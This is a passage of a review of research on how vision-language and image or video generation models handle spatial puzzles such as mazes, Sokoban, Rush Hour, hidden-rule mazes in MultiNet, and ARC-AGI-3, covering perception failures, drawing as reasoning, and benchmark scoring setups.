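The model's maze score rose nearly fivefold, even though this training included no mazes. This is the best evidence in GridProbe that misreading caused the model's failures at later stages. Among its wrong single-move predictions, the share that misplaced the player fell from 78% to 6%.

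On most of these tasks, the trained model did better from images than it had from text, so text scores are not an upper limit on what a model could do if it read the board perfectly. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking also misplaced about one cell in six on text grids, so the gap between its text and image scores understates how much it would gain from perfect reading.

In interactive Sokoban, the model went from solving 13 of 225 levels to solving 46, but deadlocks only fell from 157 to 155. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer attempts running out of moves or turns. Once the model could find the boxes, planning became the main obstacle.

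Training on solutions did not help. The researchers trained the language model on 8,000 levels with a solver's answers. Its interactive score stayed at 5.3% from images and fell from 32.4% to 18.7% from text, even though it became better at predicting the solver's text. They also trained the vision encoder and projector on 20,000 solved levels, to match the amount of board-reading data. That model solved 11.1% of mazes and no single-turn Sokoban levels. These runs trained the models only on the final list of moves, without the reasoning behind it. They are evidence that copying answers does not improve planning, but they do not show whether other kinds of training could.

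The diagnosis also implies that reading practice won't help a model with a different bottleneck. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct learned to locate every cell, but its accuracy on single moves from images stayed at 20.7%. Further training on single moves raised this to 84.3%. Even then, it tracked only 1.5% of longer sequences correctly and solved no levels, so tracking sequences of moves was a third weakness.

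A second model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, also learned to locate cells, improving from 16.7% to 92.1%, but its interactive Sokoban score rose only from 0.9% to 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it would not improve at solving. The model solved only 3.1% of levels even from text, so the prediction was fairly likely to hold anyway, and interactive mazes would have tested it better.

The new reading skill was also narrow. It carried over to unfamiliar drawings of the walls and boxes, where the model located cells with 82–92% accuracy. On mazes from another generator, the single-turn score rose from 10.7% to 64.0% when the mazes were drawn in the training style, but only from 8.0% to 16.7% when the drawing style was also new. Training lowered the score on the original VSP maze images from 49.3% to 17.5%, and on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, from 73.2% to 56.0%. The experiment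 is useful as a diagnosis, though few people would want to use a model with these losses.

### Several weaknesses at once

A model given one label can have other weaknesses. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored 51.6 points lower at locating cells from images than from text, a gap nearly as large as that of the model labelled "perception", but its label was based on its failure on single moves from text. Weaknesses can also build on one another. *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, a study of models that explore a scene over several turns, found that they misread images, especially the orientation of objects, and that their picture of the scene also drifted from turn to turn, about as fast as in text-only models.

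The visual cost (text accuracy minus image accuracy) also depends on how the text marks a cell. GridProbe marks it with an X in a second grid, so a model has to line up the two grids to identify what the cell contains. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered correctly 27.5% of the time from text and 62.1% from images, a visual cost of −34.6 points. When Zhang and colleagues instead put brackets around the cell in the original grid, the model's text score rose to 85.8%. This changed the visual cost to +23.7 points, although the model's ability to read images had not changed.

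Two strong models are too few to say that the best models in general read boards well and fail at planning. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved far more mazes from text grids than from images in Rodríguez Salgado's test. The kind of picture matters too. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on VSP's photo-realistic pictures of stacked blocks. GPT-6.1 solved 82.0% of these puzzles from images and 91.5% from text, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all of them either way. On the physical puzzles in *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs*, the older Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 of 28 levels from a text description of the game state, while the best model without such a description solved nine.

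The planning label is the least tested of the three, since nobody has trained GPT-6.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash on the skill they supposedly lack. A simpler check would be to show a model a Sokoban position and ask whether it can still be solved. GridProbe's solver already computes the answer after every push. If the strong models answered well but still pushed boxes into corners during play, the problem would be that they don't check their moves for deadlocks they can recognise.

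## Solving by drawing: generated images and video

Most of the models described so far worked through their puzzles in words, and some copied a maze into text before searching it. A person judging whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase usually pictures the sofa and turns it in their mind, which psychologists call mental imagery. Several research groups suspect that models fail at spatial puzzles because words are a poor medium for shapes and movements, and that models would do better if they made pictures as they worked.

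A model can make such pictures in three forms:

- **Latent visual tokens.** In the middle of its text, the model produces a few vectors that it never turns into words. Training pushes them towards the vectors that would represent a useful picture, such as the board after the last move. Nobody sees this picture, but the model can draw on the vectors as it continues writing.
- **Interleaved images.** A unified multimodal model writes some text, generates an image of the board, takes that image back in as input and goes on.
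- **Video.** The model receives the puzzle as the first frame and generates a clip in which a marker travels through the maze or the cars move. There is no written answer, so a program has to recover the moves from the frames.

### Puzzles that are hard to put into words

The most direct test of the idea is *MentisOculi*, which its researchers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They wanted puzzles that people solve by eye and that a model can't reduce to a short list of coordinates. There are five tasks:

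- **Form Board**: choose the pieces that together cover a silhouette without gaps or overlaps.
- **Hinge Folding**: turn the parts of a hinged chain by quarter turns until the chain matches a silhouette.
- **Paper Fold**: work out where the holes will be after someone folds a sheet, punches it and unfolds it.
- **Rush Hour**: get the red car out of the car park.
- **Sliding Puzzle**: restore a photograph by sliding its squares into an empty space.

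Each task has five levels, requiring from one to five steps, with 30 puzzles per level. Most of the analysis uses Rush Hour. On the usual board, a model can write down each vehicle's row and columns and then ignore the picture. In this version, the cars sit at odd angles and off any grid, so whether one will hit another depends on their exact outlines. The moves are still simple, since the player only names a car and says "forward" or "backward".

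Gemini 3 Pro did best, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, but at level 5 all the models were at or below chance. Five people who tried Rush Hour still solved more than 60% of the puzzles at that level.

A score below chance in Rush Hour is less bad than it sounds. Chance there is the success rate of a player who makes six random moves and wins if the red car gets out at any point. The models often stopped after fewer moves, so they had fewer opportunities to get lucky. The results at level 1, where one move is enough, are more informative. Apart from Gemini 3, the models reliably beat chance at that level only on Form Board, so most of them had trouble finding even a single correct move in the picture, before any planning was needed.

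The human score is closer to an upper limit than to an average, because all five participants were PhD students and two had co-written the paper and knew the puzzles well. They had at most 30 seconds per puzzle and were told to answer as quickly as possible. Gemini 3 did about as well as the participants when the researchers counted only human answers given within a cutoff of 5 to 10 seconds. The participants weren't working to that cutoff, so people given a ten-second limit might have beaten Gemini 3.

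The models are also about a year old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with models from late 2026. Newer models solve nearly all small maze images, so the level 5 scores may well be out of date. But those mazes have a regular grid, which this test omits by design.

### The car park as a list of numbers

The researchers then described the same car parks in text, giving each one's size and exit position, and each car's centre, dimensions, angle and line of travel. Most people would find this version very hard, because they would have to calculate where tilted rectangles collide. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well with the text as people did with the pictures.

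Once the models had the measurements, they worked out the collisions and planned the moves in text, which is evidence against the idea that words are the obstacle. They had failed to get the measurements from the picture, the same weakness that printed row and column numbers reduced on ordinary boards.

A drawing could still help by making the board easier to read, as Nano Banana 2's own coordinate grids did. Zhu and colleagues recommend that models draw whatever they have trouble seeing instead of just drawing more steps, because much of the gain previously reported from drawing each step came from a leaked step count.

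### Drawing the moves

On Rush Hour, the versions of Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.5 that generate images while reasoning generally did worse than the versions that reason only in text. The Gemini 3 version's drawings often followed the correct moves closely on easy puzzles. On harder ones, it drew exits that didn't exist and added or removed cars, and the errors built up from one picture to the next.

To test whether bad drawings fully explained the models' poor results, the researchers replaced them with correct ones. These pictures show the solution one step at a time, so a model only has to name what changed between each picture and the next. With these pictures, both Gemini versions rose far above chance and above their text-only counterparts in Form Board. In Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, the correct pictures only brought them level with those counterparts. In Rush Hour and the Sliding Puzzle,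 the models still did not reliably beat chance.

The paper concludes that models can't make use of visual thoughts. But the pictures already showed the solution, so this looks more like another failure to read images. The failure is also specific to the image generators. An appendix reports that GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which reason in text, benefited considerably more from the same pictures. Their improvement doesn't show that imagery helps with planning, because these models didn't have to plan.

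The image generators' drawings also often disagreed with their text. The researchers worked out which Rush Hour moves the drawings implied and compared them with the moves in the text. Even at level 1, about half of the puzzles that a model solved were correct only in the drawings or only in the text. Two independent solvers that were each right two-thirds of the time would produce the same proportion. Some level 1 puzzles were correct in the drawings but wrong in the text, but from level 2 onwards most of the correct solutions were in the text.

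Several standard ways of improving a model's reasoning made little difference on Rush Hour. Worked examples, with or without pictures, did not help consistently beyond level 1. Neither did 57 variants of the prompt, or tools, which the model mostly used to crop and resize the image. GPT-5.1 wrote 13 times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort but scored almost the same. The large gains on maze images came from switching reasoning from off to on, a comparison *MentisOculi* did not test. Still, the Rush Hour result suggests that more thinking can't make up for a misread picture. People took longer over harder puzzles, while Gemini 3 used no more tokens at level 5 than at level 3.

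### Latent pictures compared with plain text

The test of latent tokens was the fairest, because the researchers trained the same base models with and without them. They used two published methods, Mirage and Latent Sketchpad, and 1,000 Rush Hour puzzles with solutions. The table shows how many of the 30 test puzzles at each level the trained models solved.

| Level | Mirage, latent | Mirage, text only | Latent Sketchpad, latent | Latent Sketchpad, text only |
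| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| 2 | 29 | 28 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **85** | **88** | **50** | **63** |

Differences of a few puzzles could be luck, but the latent versions did no better than the text-only versions despite training for longer and on correct pictures of the solution, which the text-only versions never received. Training helped a great deal. Mirage beat all the untrained models at levels 2 and 3, although it started from a much weaker model than Gemini 3, and its text-only version did nearly as well there.

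On this evidence, the examples produced the improvement and the latent pictures added little or nothing. But a thousand examples is not many for learning a new way to reason, so a larger experiment could give a different result.

### A maze solved on video

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, made the best-known case for video. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, which develops the model they tested, Veo 3. They compare the frames of a video to the written steps of a language model and call the result a "chain of frames". Each frame changes the previous one slightly, so the model could in principle work through a problem by animating it. (Wiedemer later also co-wrote the much more sceptical *MentisOculi*.)

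In one test, Veo 3 received a picture of a maze and a prompt to animate a red circle sliding along the white path to a green one. The model had no special training for this task. It made ten eight-second clips of each maze, and at least one clip was correct for 78% of the 5×5 mazes. The figure for its predecessor, Veo 2, was 14%.

Allowing ten attempts per maze is generous. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per clip would be enough to solve about 78% of them, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. If some were harder than others, the average rate must have been higher than 14%. In another test, in which a mouse had to find its way to some cheese, two of 12 clips succeeded.

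Wiedemer and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered in text. It did better than Veo 3 on small mazes given as text grids, but fell behind at 9×9 and did poorly with images at every size. They see this as an advantage of solving a visual task step by step in a visual medium. But the image generator Nano Banana, which draws the whole route at once, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes. Veo 3's advantage over Gemini on those mazes therefore probably did not come from generating a sequence of frames.

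Hand-drawn mazes without a regular grid give stronger evidence for video, since Veo 3 solved some of them and Nano Banana solved none. Veo 3 may not have found these routes itself, because Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the image, which makes help from the language model unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

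### Catching a route that goes through a wall

Three months later, *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) reported much lower scores. It tested three video generators and five image generators on 240 mazes, from 3×3 to 13×13, with five attempts at each maze. Nano Banana Pro scored highest, at 9.2%. Among the video generators, Veo 3 scored 3.7%, and Sora 2 and Wan 2.2 scored 0%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, which answered in text, scored 55.7% and 59.3%.

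A video is harder to mark than a list of moves. The last frame may show the marker on the goal even though it slid through a wall on the way, and at 24 frames per second the collision may be over in a moment. The program that Cai and colleagues wrote therefore goes through the clip frame by frame:

1. It finds the walls, the marker and the goal by their colours.
2. It records the marker's position in each frame, 192 of them for Veo 3, and joins the positions into a path.
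3. It lays this path over the original maze and rejects the clip if more than 5% of the path crosses walls.
4. It compares the layout in every frame with the original and uses the worst match, so a wall that disappears briefly still counts.
5. It checks that the path covers nearly all of the correct route, without long detours.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the videos. It accepted between 39% and 52% of Veo 3's clips, depending on the type and size of maze. The frame-by-frame program accepted at most 11.5% in any group, and none for mazes larger than 5×5. Human reviewers agreed that Gemini had missed fast movements through walls. Any video score based on a model's judgement is therefore suspect, particularly on large mazes.

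The program's results also make the two Veo 3 studies look less contradictory, because most of the apparent gap comes from giving the model ten attempts. The program accepted about 11% of single clips on mazes up to 5×5, and the 78% success rate over ten attempts implies a rate of at least 14% per clip.

However, the program may be too strict about layouts. It requires a match of more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of Veo 3's successful clips scored about 0.80 because the video was a different size from the original picture. If the resize had been slightly worse, the program would have rejected a correct solution. The results for GPT-image-1.5 are also odd. According to the program, this model altered 96–98% of the easy mazes but almost none of the hard ones. It is hard to see why a model that can copy a 13×13 maze could not copy a 3×3 one.

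The program detected a changed layout in every video Sora 2 made, yet in *Reasoning via Video* (2025) the same model scored at least 95 out of 100 for preserving the layout in four kinds of maze and in Sokoban. The two tests use different pictures and measures, and how well a model appears to preserve walls clearly depends on both.

Cai and colleagues report 96–100% agreement between their program and human markers on mazes. When nearly every clip fails, a program that rejected all of them would agree with people most of the time. The agreement supports the conclusion that the generators did badly, but it is a poor measure of how often the program rejects a good solution.

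The gap between the generators and Gemini is also partly due to the different outputs they had to produce. A text answer can't blur a wall or move the goal, while a model that can work out the route may still fail to draw it neatly inside a narrow corridor. Untidy drawing alone doesn't explain the failures of Wan 2.2, which kept the mazes intact but went through walls in 82–100% of its videos. It may explain some of the failures of the better image generators.

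### Plausible steps and wrong endings

*ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang et al., 2026) grades both the steps and the final result on 20 kinds of task, including mazes, jigsaws and Klotski. Veo 3 scored 31.9 out of 100 and Sora 2 Pro scored 34.8 for steps that moved towards the correct solution, but their final frames were correct only 8.4% and 10.1% of the time. The paper calls this an "illusion of reasoning".

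The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a video that gets three of five steps right earns partial credit for its steps but none for its result. A gap like this would appear even if the model's reasoning were sound up to the point where it failed. The scores also come from a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the correct answer to compare with and agreed with human experts on about three-quarters of the ratings.

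Breaking the work into stages gave mixed results. Han and colleagues had a language model plan each task as a series of drawings, which an image generator then made one at a time. The share of correct results rose from 13.4% to 19.7% for GPT-image-1 and from 16.3% to 22.3% for Nano Banana, but fell from 46.4% to 40.2% for Nano Banana Pro. The strongest model had less to gain from a plan, and each extra picture could still introduce errors.

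### Training a model to draw solutions

All these generators were trained mainly to make pictures that look right. Probably few of their training examples showed a solved maze, so low scores may reflect too little training on the task.

Han and colleagues tested this with Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open image generator that solved 2% of their mazes. They trained it on 10,000 mazes of one size, first on correct drawings and then with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes several attempts and is trained to produce more like the best-scoring ones. The test mazes ranged from 2×2 to 7×7.

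| Size of the training mazes | After correct drawings | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 11% | 59% |
| 6×6 | 43% | 81% |
| 8×8 | 39% | 97% |

Nano Banana Pro, without this training, solved 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro again judged the answers, but a route in a still picture is much easier to judge than a moving marker, and an improvement from 2% to 97% is too large to be explained by judging errors. An image generator can evidently learn to find a route through a small maze and draw it without writing any text. Language models already solve mazes of this size in text, though, so the result doesn't show that pictures have an advantage.

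Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended such training to many kinds of task in *VBVR-Pro*. They wrote programs that generate 300 kinds of visual problem, including mazes, Sudoku and block rotation. They trained nine open image and video generators on 250 of these and used the other 50 to test whether the skills carry over. A separate program scores each answer from 0 to 1 with rules for that task. The score drops sharply if the answer breaks a strict rule, such as the ban on crossing walls.

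All nine models improved, by an average of 0.40 on new examples of the tasks they had practised and 0.18 on unfamiliar kinds of task. The best was a version of Wan2.2, a video generator, whose overall score rose from 0.182 to 0.670, still well below human level. On the unfamiliar tasks it scored 0.532, less than the 0.648 that Nano Banana Pro scored without this training. The trained models had learned something general, but much of the improvement was specific to the tasks they had practised.

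For reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues started from a smaller Wan2.2 model that had already been trained on the examples. They used the scoring programs as the reward, so a video could not earn a reward just by looking convincing. Small random variations changed a video's colours and textures but not its route, which gave the model nothing to learn from. The team therefore used a sampling method with enough noise to make the marker turn left in one attempt and right in another, while keeping the picture clean.

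The model's score rose from 0.470 to 0.548. Further ordinary training on the same 50,000 problems gave 0.503, and reinforcement learning with a model as judge gave 0.508. The programs' advantage also held on unfamiliar tasks. Before this stage of training, the marker in one maze jumped between unconnected places, but afterwards it mostly followed the corridors to the goal.

### Pictures as working memory

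Xu and colleagues also examined what the intermediate pictures contribute. One of their best models, SenseNova-U1, alternates between text and images before it draws its final answer, and the researchers interfered with these steps while the trained model worked.

| Change to the intermediate steps | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.638 |
| No text | 0.533 |
| Text that contradicts the solution, such as "right" for "left" | 0.530 |
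| Heavy noise over the images | 0.190 |
| No images | 0.099 |

They conclude that the model reasons mainly in pictures, with language in a supporting role. That may be true of this model, but its training made it likely, because it learned from solutions shown as sequences of images and had to answer with an image. A model that draws the final board probably copies most of it from the previous picture. Removing that picture would then ruin the answer even if the model had found the solution another way.

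A less drastic experiment gives a better idea of how much intermediate images help. The model scored 0.527 when Xu and colleagues trained it with one image in place of several intermediate ones, and 0.629 when they kept all the images but replaced the text with meaningless filler. In ThinkMorph, a weaker model, the loss from having a single image was only 0.024. Intermediate images seem to help a model that has to answer with an image, but the size of the benefit varies a lot between models.

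No model in these experiments learned to solve the same problems in text, so the experiments can't compare pictures with words. *MentisOculi* did make that comparison for latent tokens on one puzzle, and found no advantage over text. Its results on a text version of Rush Hour are also evidence against the view that models fail because they reason in words. Drawing did not help the models of 2025 on most of the tasks tried so far. No one has yet tested whether a model with enough practice in drawing would beat an equally well-trained model that writes.

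A fair test would train two copies of one unified model on the same puzzles with the same amount of compute. One copy would learn from written solutions and the other from solutions with a picture after each step. Both would give their final moves in text, so neither would lose marks for imprecise drawing. The best puzzles for finding a difference would be those on boards without a grid, which are the hardest to describe in words. The pictures would have to help a great deal to justify their price. In *MentisOculi*, a single attempt by Veo 3.1 cost $3.20, more than 60,000 times as much as a text answer from Gemini 2.5, and was about as likely to be right.

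## Play in environments whose rules are not explained

In nearly all the puzzles covered so far, the model knew the rules or could read them in the prompt. GPT-6.1, for example, scored 81% on interactive Sokoban, a game with known rules. When nobody explains the rules, the model also has to discover them by acting.

Suppose a maze has a closed gate and, several cells away, a circle on the floor. The player can walk, pick something up or "toggle" something, but does not know what the circle is for. To find out, the player tries an action, compares the board before and after, guesses what caused any change and tests the guess with another action. The player now has to use moves both to get closer to the goal and to gain information. These aims can conflict, since the most useful next step may be a detour to the circle.

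Failed attempts are hard to interpret. If toggling the circle does nothing, the circle may be a decoration, or the player may have used the wrong action or stood in the wrong place. But the player can only try picking up or toggling the circle, either while standing on it or while facing it from the next cell. Four attempts therefore cover every combination, as long as the player remembers which ones have failed.

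### Keys, doors, switches and gates

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tests this kind of discovery with MultiNet v2.0, a set of mazes that its makers released as a preview in November 2026. The mazes range from 8×8 to 14×14 cells. The model can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle or declare that it is done. It knows these actions and the goal, but not what any object does. The objects work as follows:

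- **Key**: the player picks it up while standing on it.
- **Door**: the player toggles it from the next cell, and it opens only if the player holds the matching key, which has the same colour.
- **Switch**: the player toggles it while standing on it, and its gate opens at once. The switch looks like a circle on a tile.
- **Decoys**: some mazes also contain wrong keys, switches that do nothing and dead ends.

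Designers can combine these objects so that the player must use them in a particular order, for instance by putting a switch behind a locked door. They can also add or remove one kind of object without changing anything else, which makes it easier to tell what caused a failure.

A solver program finds the shortest solution by breadth-first search. Its states include the player's position and direction, the keys in hand, and which doors and gates are open. It can start from any state, so it can also measure how much of the work remains when an attempt fails. If d(start) is the number of actions the shortest solution needs at the start and d(final) is the number still needed at the end, the progress score is

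p = 1 − d(final)/d(start).

Suppose a maze needs 40 actions: 10 to reach a switch, 1 to toggle it, 12 to reach the gate and 17 to get from there to the goal. A player who toggles the switch and stops at the gate has 17 actions left and scores 1 − 17/40, or about 0.58. A player who walks over the switch without toggling it and stops at the closed gate has to go back and needs at least 42 more actions, so the score is about −0.05. A measure based only on distance to the goal would give both players the same score.

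The researchers first tested three models on 50 mazes, then added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The table splits the results by whether the maze had a switch and gate.

| Model | Solved, no switch | Solved, with switch | Average progress | Forward moves that hit a wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.14 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.18 | 52% |
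| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.18 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.34 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.45 | 7% |

The first three models succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts, all in mazes that needed 45 actions or fewer. Astra and Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18 of 100, including several mazes that needed 77 to 89 actions, so long routes were no longer the main obstacle. Together, the five models solved 12 of the 15 mazes that have no switch. A model that never learns how switches work can't score above 30% on this test.

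### What the models tried

In 38 of their 105 attempts at switch mazes, the first three models stood on a working switch and needed only to toggle it to open its gate, but they flipped only two switches in total. They also opened 15 doors, and the researchers conclude that the models could carry out actions but failed to discover what an unfamiliar object does. Keys and doors appear often in the models' training data, and a key's colour matches its door, but nothing in the picture connects the circle to the gate.

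The success with doors matters here because a test of discovery means little if models can't carry out the actions it requires. In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026) tested five models from 2025 on *The Incredible Machine 2*, a computer game about building contraptions. None of the models solved any of the six full puzzles, but they were already failing at basic operations such as moving and rotating a part with the mouse. The prompts also explained the game, and the puzzles were designed to avoid trial and error, so the result is weak evidence about discovering rules.

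On MultiNet, the three older models hardly experimented. They used toggle 132 times in 150 attempts. (The paper gives the same count for the 105 attempts at switch mazes, but the total must include doors that the models opened in other mazes.) Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned less after a move that changed nothing (a median of 234 tokens) than after a move that made progress (579), even though it had more to learn in the first case.

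The newer models experimented more, but not systematically. Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and toggled closed gates 66 times, which together come to fewer than four attempts per switch maze. It never toggled a switch while standing on it. Opus 5.5 tried to pick up switches 108 times and to toggle gates 199 times, but tried to toggle a switch only once.

Doors and switches are less comparable than the researchers suggest. Both take a single toggle, but a door responds to a player facing it from the next cell, while a switch responds only to a player standing on it. Opening a door first shows a model that toggle works on the object ahead, which may mislead it when it reaches a switch. Opus 5.5 had a similar problem with keys, which it tried to pick up 570 times from the next cell and only seven times while standing on them. All eight of its failures in mazes without a switch ended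 with this mistake. The model may have learned to reach from the next cell from MiniGrid, the software on which MultiNet is built, where this is the correct way to pick up a key.

Opus 5.5 therefore failed to revise a familiar rule even when the object was familiar. That is still a failure to learn by acting, but it suggests that the switch's strange look is only part of the difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion rests on one unfamiliar mechanism and plan to add others. They also have no scores for people, who might find it just as odd that they can't pick up a key from the next cell.

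Some attempts may have ended too early. A run stops when the model reaches the goal, uses three times as many actions as the shortest solution or stalls. The paper defines a stall as 30 consecutive steps without a change in position, keys or mechanisms. Yet all of Astra's failures ended in a stall, even though it covered a median of seven cells in its last 30 steps. The program must have been applying a different rule, perhaps that the player has to reach a new cell every 30 steps. Such a rule could stop a model that was walking back across a large maze to test a switch. Early stopping can't explain why models didn't use switches they were already standing on.

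### Why the researchers chose images without text

Before the main test, the researchers compared 12 ways of running it on 15 separate mazes with the three older models. Each version except the baseline changed one thing, and 45 attempts were possible under each. These are the most informative results:

| Version | Solved, of 45 |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline: image plus a text description of the board, one action at a time | 27 |
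| Prompt also explains how each mechanism works | 25 |
| Prompt reduced to the task and the actions | 27 |
| Extended thinking switched on | 30 |
| Model plans several steps per reply | 20 |
| Model gives the whole plan in one reply | 11 |
| Only the current image, without earlier ones | 14 |
| No text description of the board | 5 |

Removing the text description had by far the largest effect, cutting the number of solved mazes from 27 to 5. The researchers chose this hardest version for the main test because they wanted to measure whether a model can tell what an action did by comparing two pictures, and a text description would have revealed part of the answer. They also argue that many real programs return only a view of the screen. They warn that the low scores measure play from images alone and are weak evidence of what the same models could do with more information.

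The preliminary test also casts doubt on whether discovering rules is the main obstacle in general. Explaining the mechanisms did not help the models when they had a text description. Either they could already work out the rules, or the description revealed the rules, for instance by calling the circle a switch.

They may even have solved mazes with switches in this test. If switches were as common there as in the main set, only four or five of the 15 mazes had none. Those could account for at most 15 of the 27 solutions, and the rest would have to come from mazes with a switch. But switches may have been less common in the preliminary mazes.

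The most useful version, which is not among the 12, would give the models only images but tell them that toggling a circle while standing on it opens a gate. If they then solved the switch mazes, the obstacle in the main test was discovering this rule. Otherwise, it was something else, such as reading the picture or planning.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games, in March 2026. Players are not told the rules or the goal. In tests with about 500 members of the public, people solved every game.

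Models receive the board as text. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the input as a 64×64 grid of numbers, each standing for one of 16 colours, and a list of legal actions. The model has to work out which groups of numbers are objects, which object it controls and what counts as winning.

The score depends on whether the model finishes a level and how many actions it takes. A model gets full marks for a level if it takes no more actions than a baseline taken from people playing for the first time. If it takes more, the formula divides the baseline by the model's action count and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level. A score below 1% can therefore include some levels that a model finished slowly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores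 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the published games.

Zeng and colleagues put the best model's score at launch at 0.51%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the leader at the end of June. Scores then rose rapidly. The table draws on ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and on a news report by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

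| Model | Released | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the setup, but its figures for the other recent models in the table match their adapted scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved every interactive maze in the tests by Zhang and colleagues but has only 35% on ARC Prize's list, so playing well with known rules evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can work out unknown ones.

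### What the adapted setup remembers

The two setups differ in how much information the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, as ARC Prize defines it, a model can carry forward notes it selects. In the adapted setup, it also uses the memory features its developer built.

According to OpenAI, the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. That is only about 42 boards of 4,096 cells, even at one character per cell. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

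According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common setup without special settings allows fair comparisons between companies. The two sides also disagreed about whether this setup put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. ARC Prize has since decided to report scores from both the standard setup and the adapted one. This seems sensible, because the standard setup compares models on equal terms and the adapted one is closer to how people use them.

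Much of the adapted setup's benefit for GPT-6 Astra probably came from a better record of what had happened in the game, rather than from keeping the model's private reasoning. The setup raised the model's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort. It also raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little private reasoning to keep.

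Successful systems also keep track of their guesses. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open Qwen model to build a system that tests a guess with a few moves at a time. The system records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can still use after the conversation grows too long. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC Prize competition. Zeng and colleagues had models write the suspected rules as a program, compare its predictions with the recorded moves and revise it when they disagreed. Scores on the published games reached about 99%, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 1.5% on unpublished games in the standard setup. Games with weaker scores got a second run with Claude Fable 5, and the better score counted. Even so, Opus 4.8 must have been able to infer far more than its standard score reflected.

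GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, for the rules of combat, for the patrols, and for checking its predictions against the board. In the adapted setup, which had no such tools, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was not finding the rules by trying everything.

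In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the published games when given manuals that GPT-5.6 had written while playing them. If the manuals contain only rules, this suggests that discovering the rules is harder than following them. The manuals may also contain solutions to particular levels, which would make the result less interesting.

### Why the two tests disagree

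MultiNet tested GPT-6 Astra at the "xhigh" level of reasoning effort, and ARC Prize also reports scores for the model at that level. The table compares the conditions of the two tests.

| | MultiNet v2.0 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Image | Text grid | Text grid |
| Goal | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Earlier boards | Last three | As many as fit in the limit | All, with older ones summarised |
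| Earlier reasoning | Deleted | Only the model's own notes | Kept |
| GPT-6 Astra's score | 22% of mazes | 59.3% | 98.4% |

A model that scored 98.4% on games with hidden rules solved 0 of 35 switch mazes, which is striking even though the two scores measure different things.

Model version can't explain the difference in results, since the model is the same. Claude Opus 4.8 did badly on both tests without special help, so there is little difference to explain. Opus 5.5 has no published ARC-AGI-3 score.

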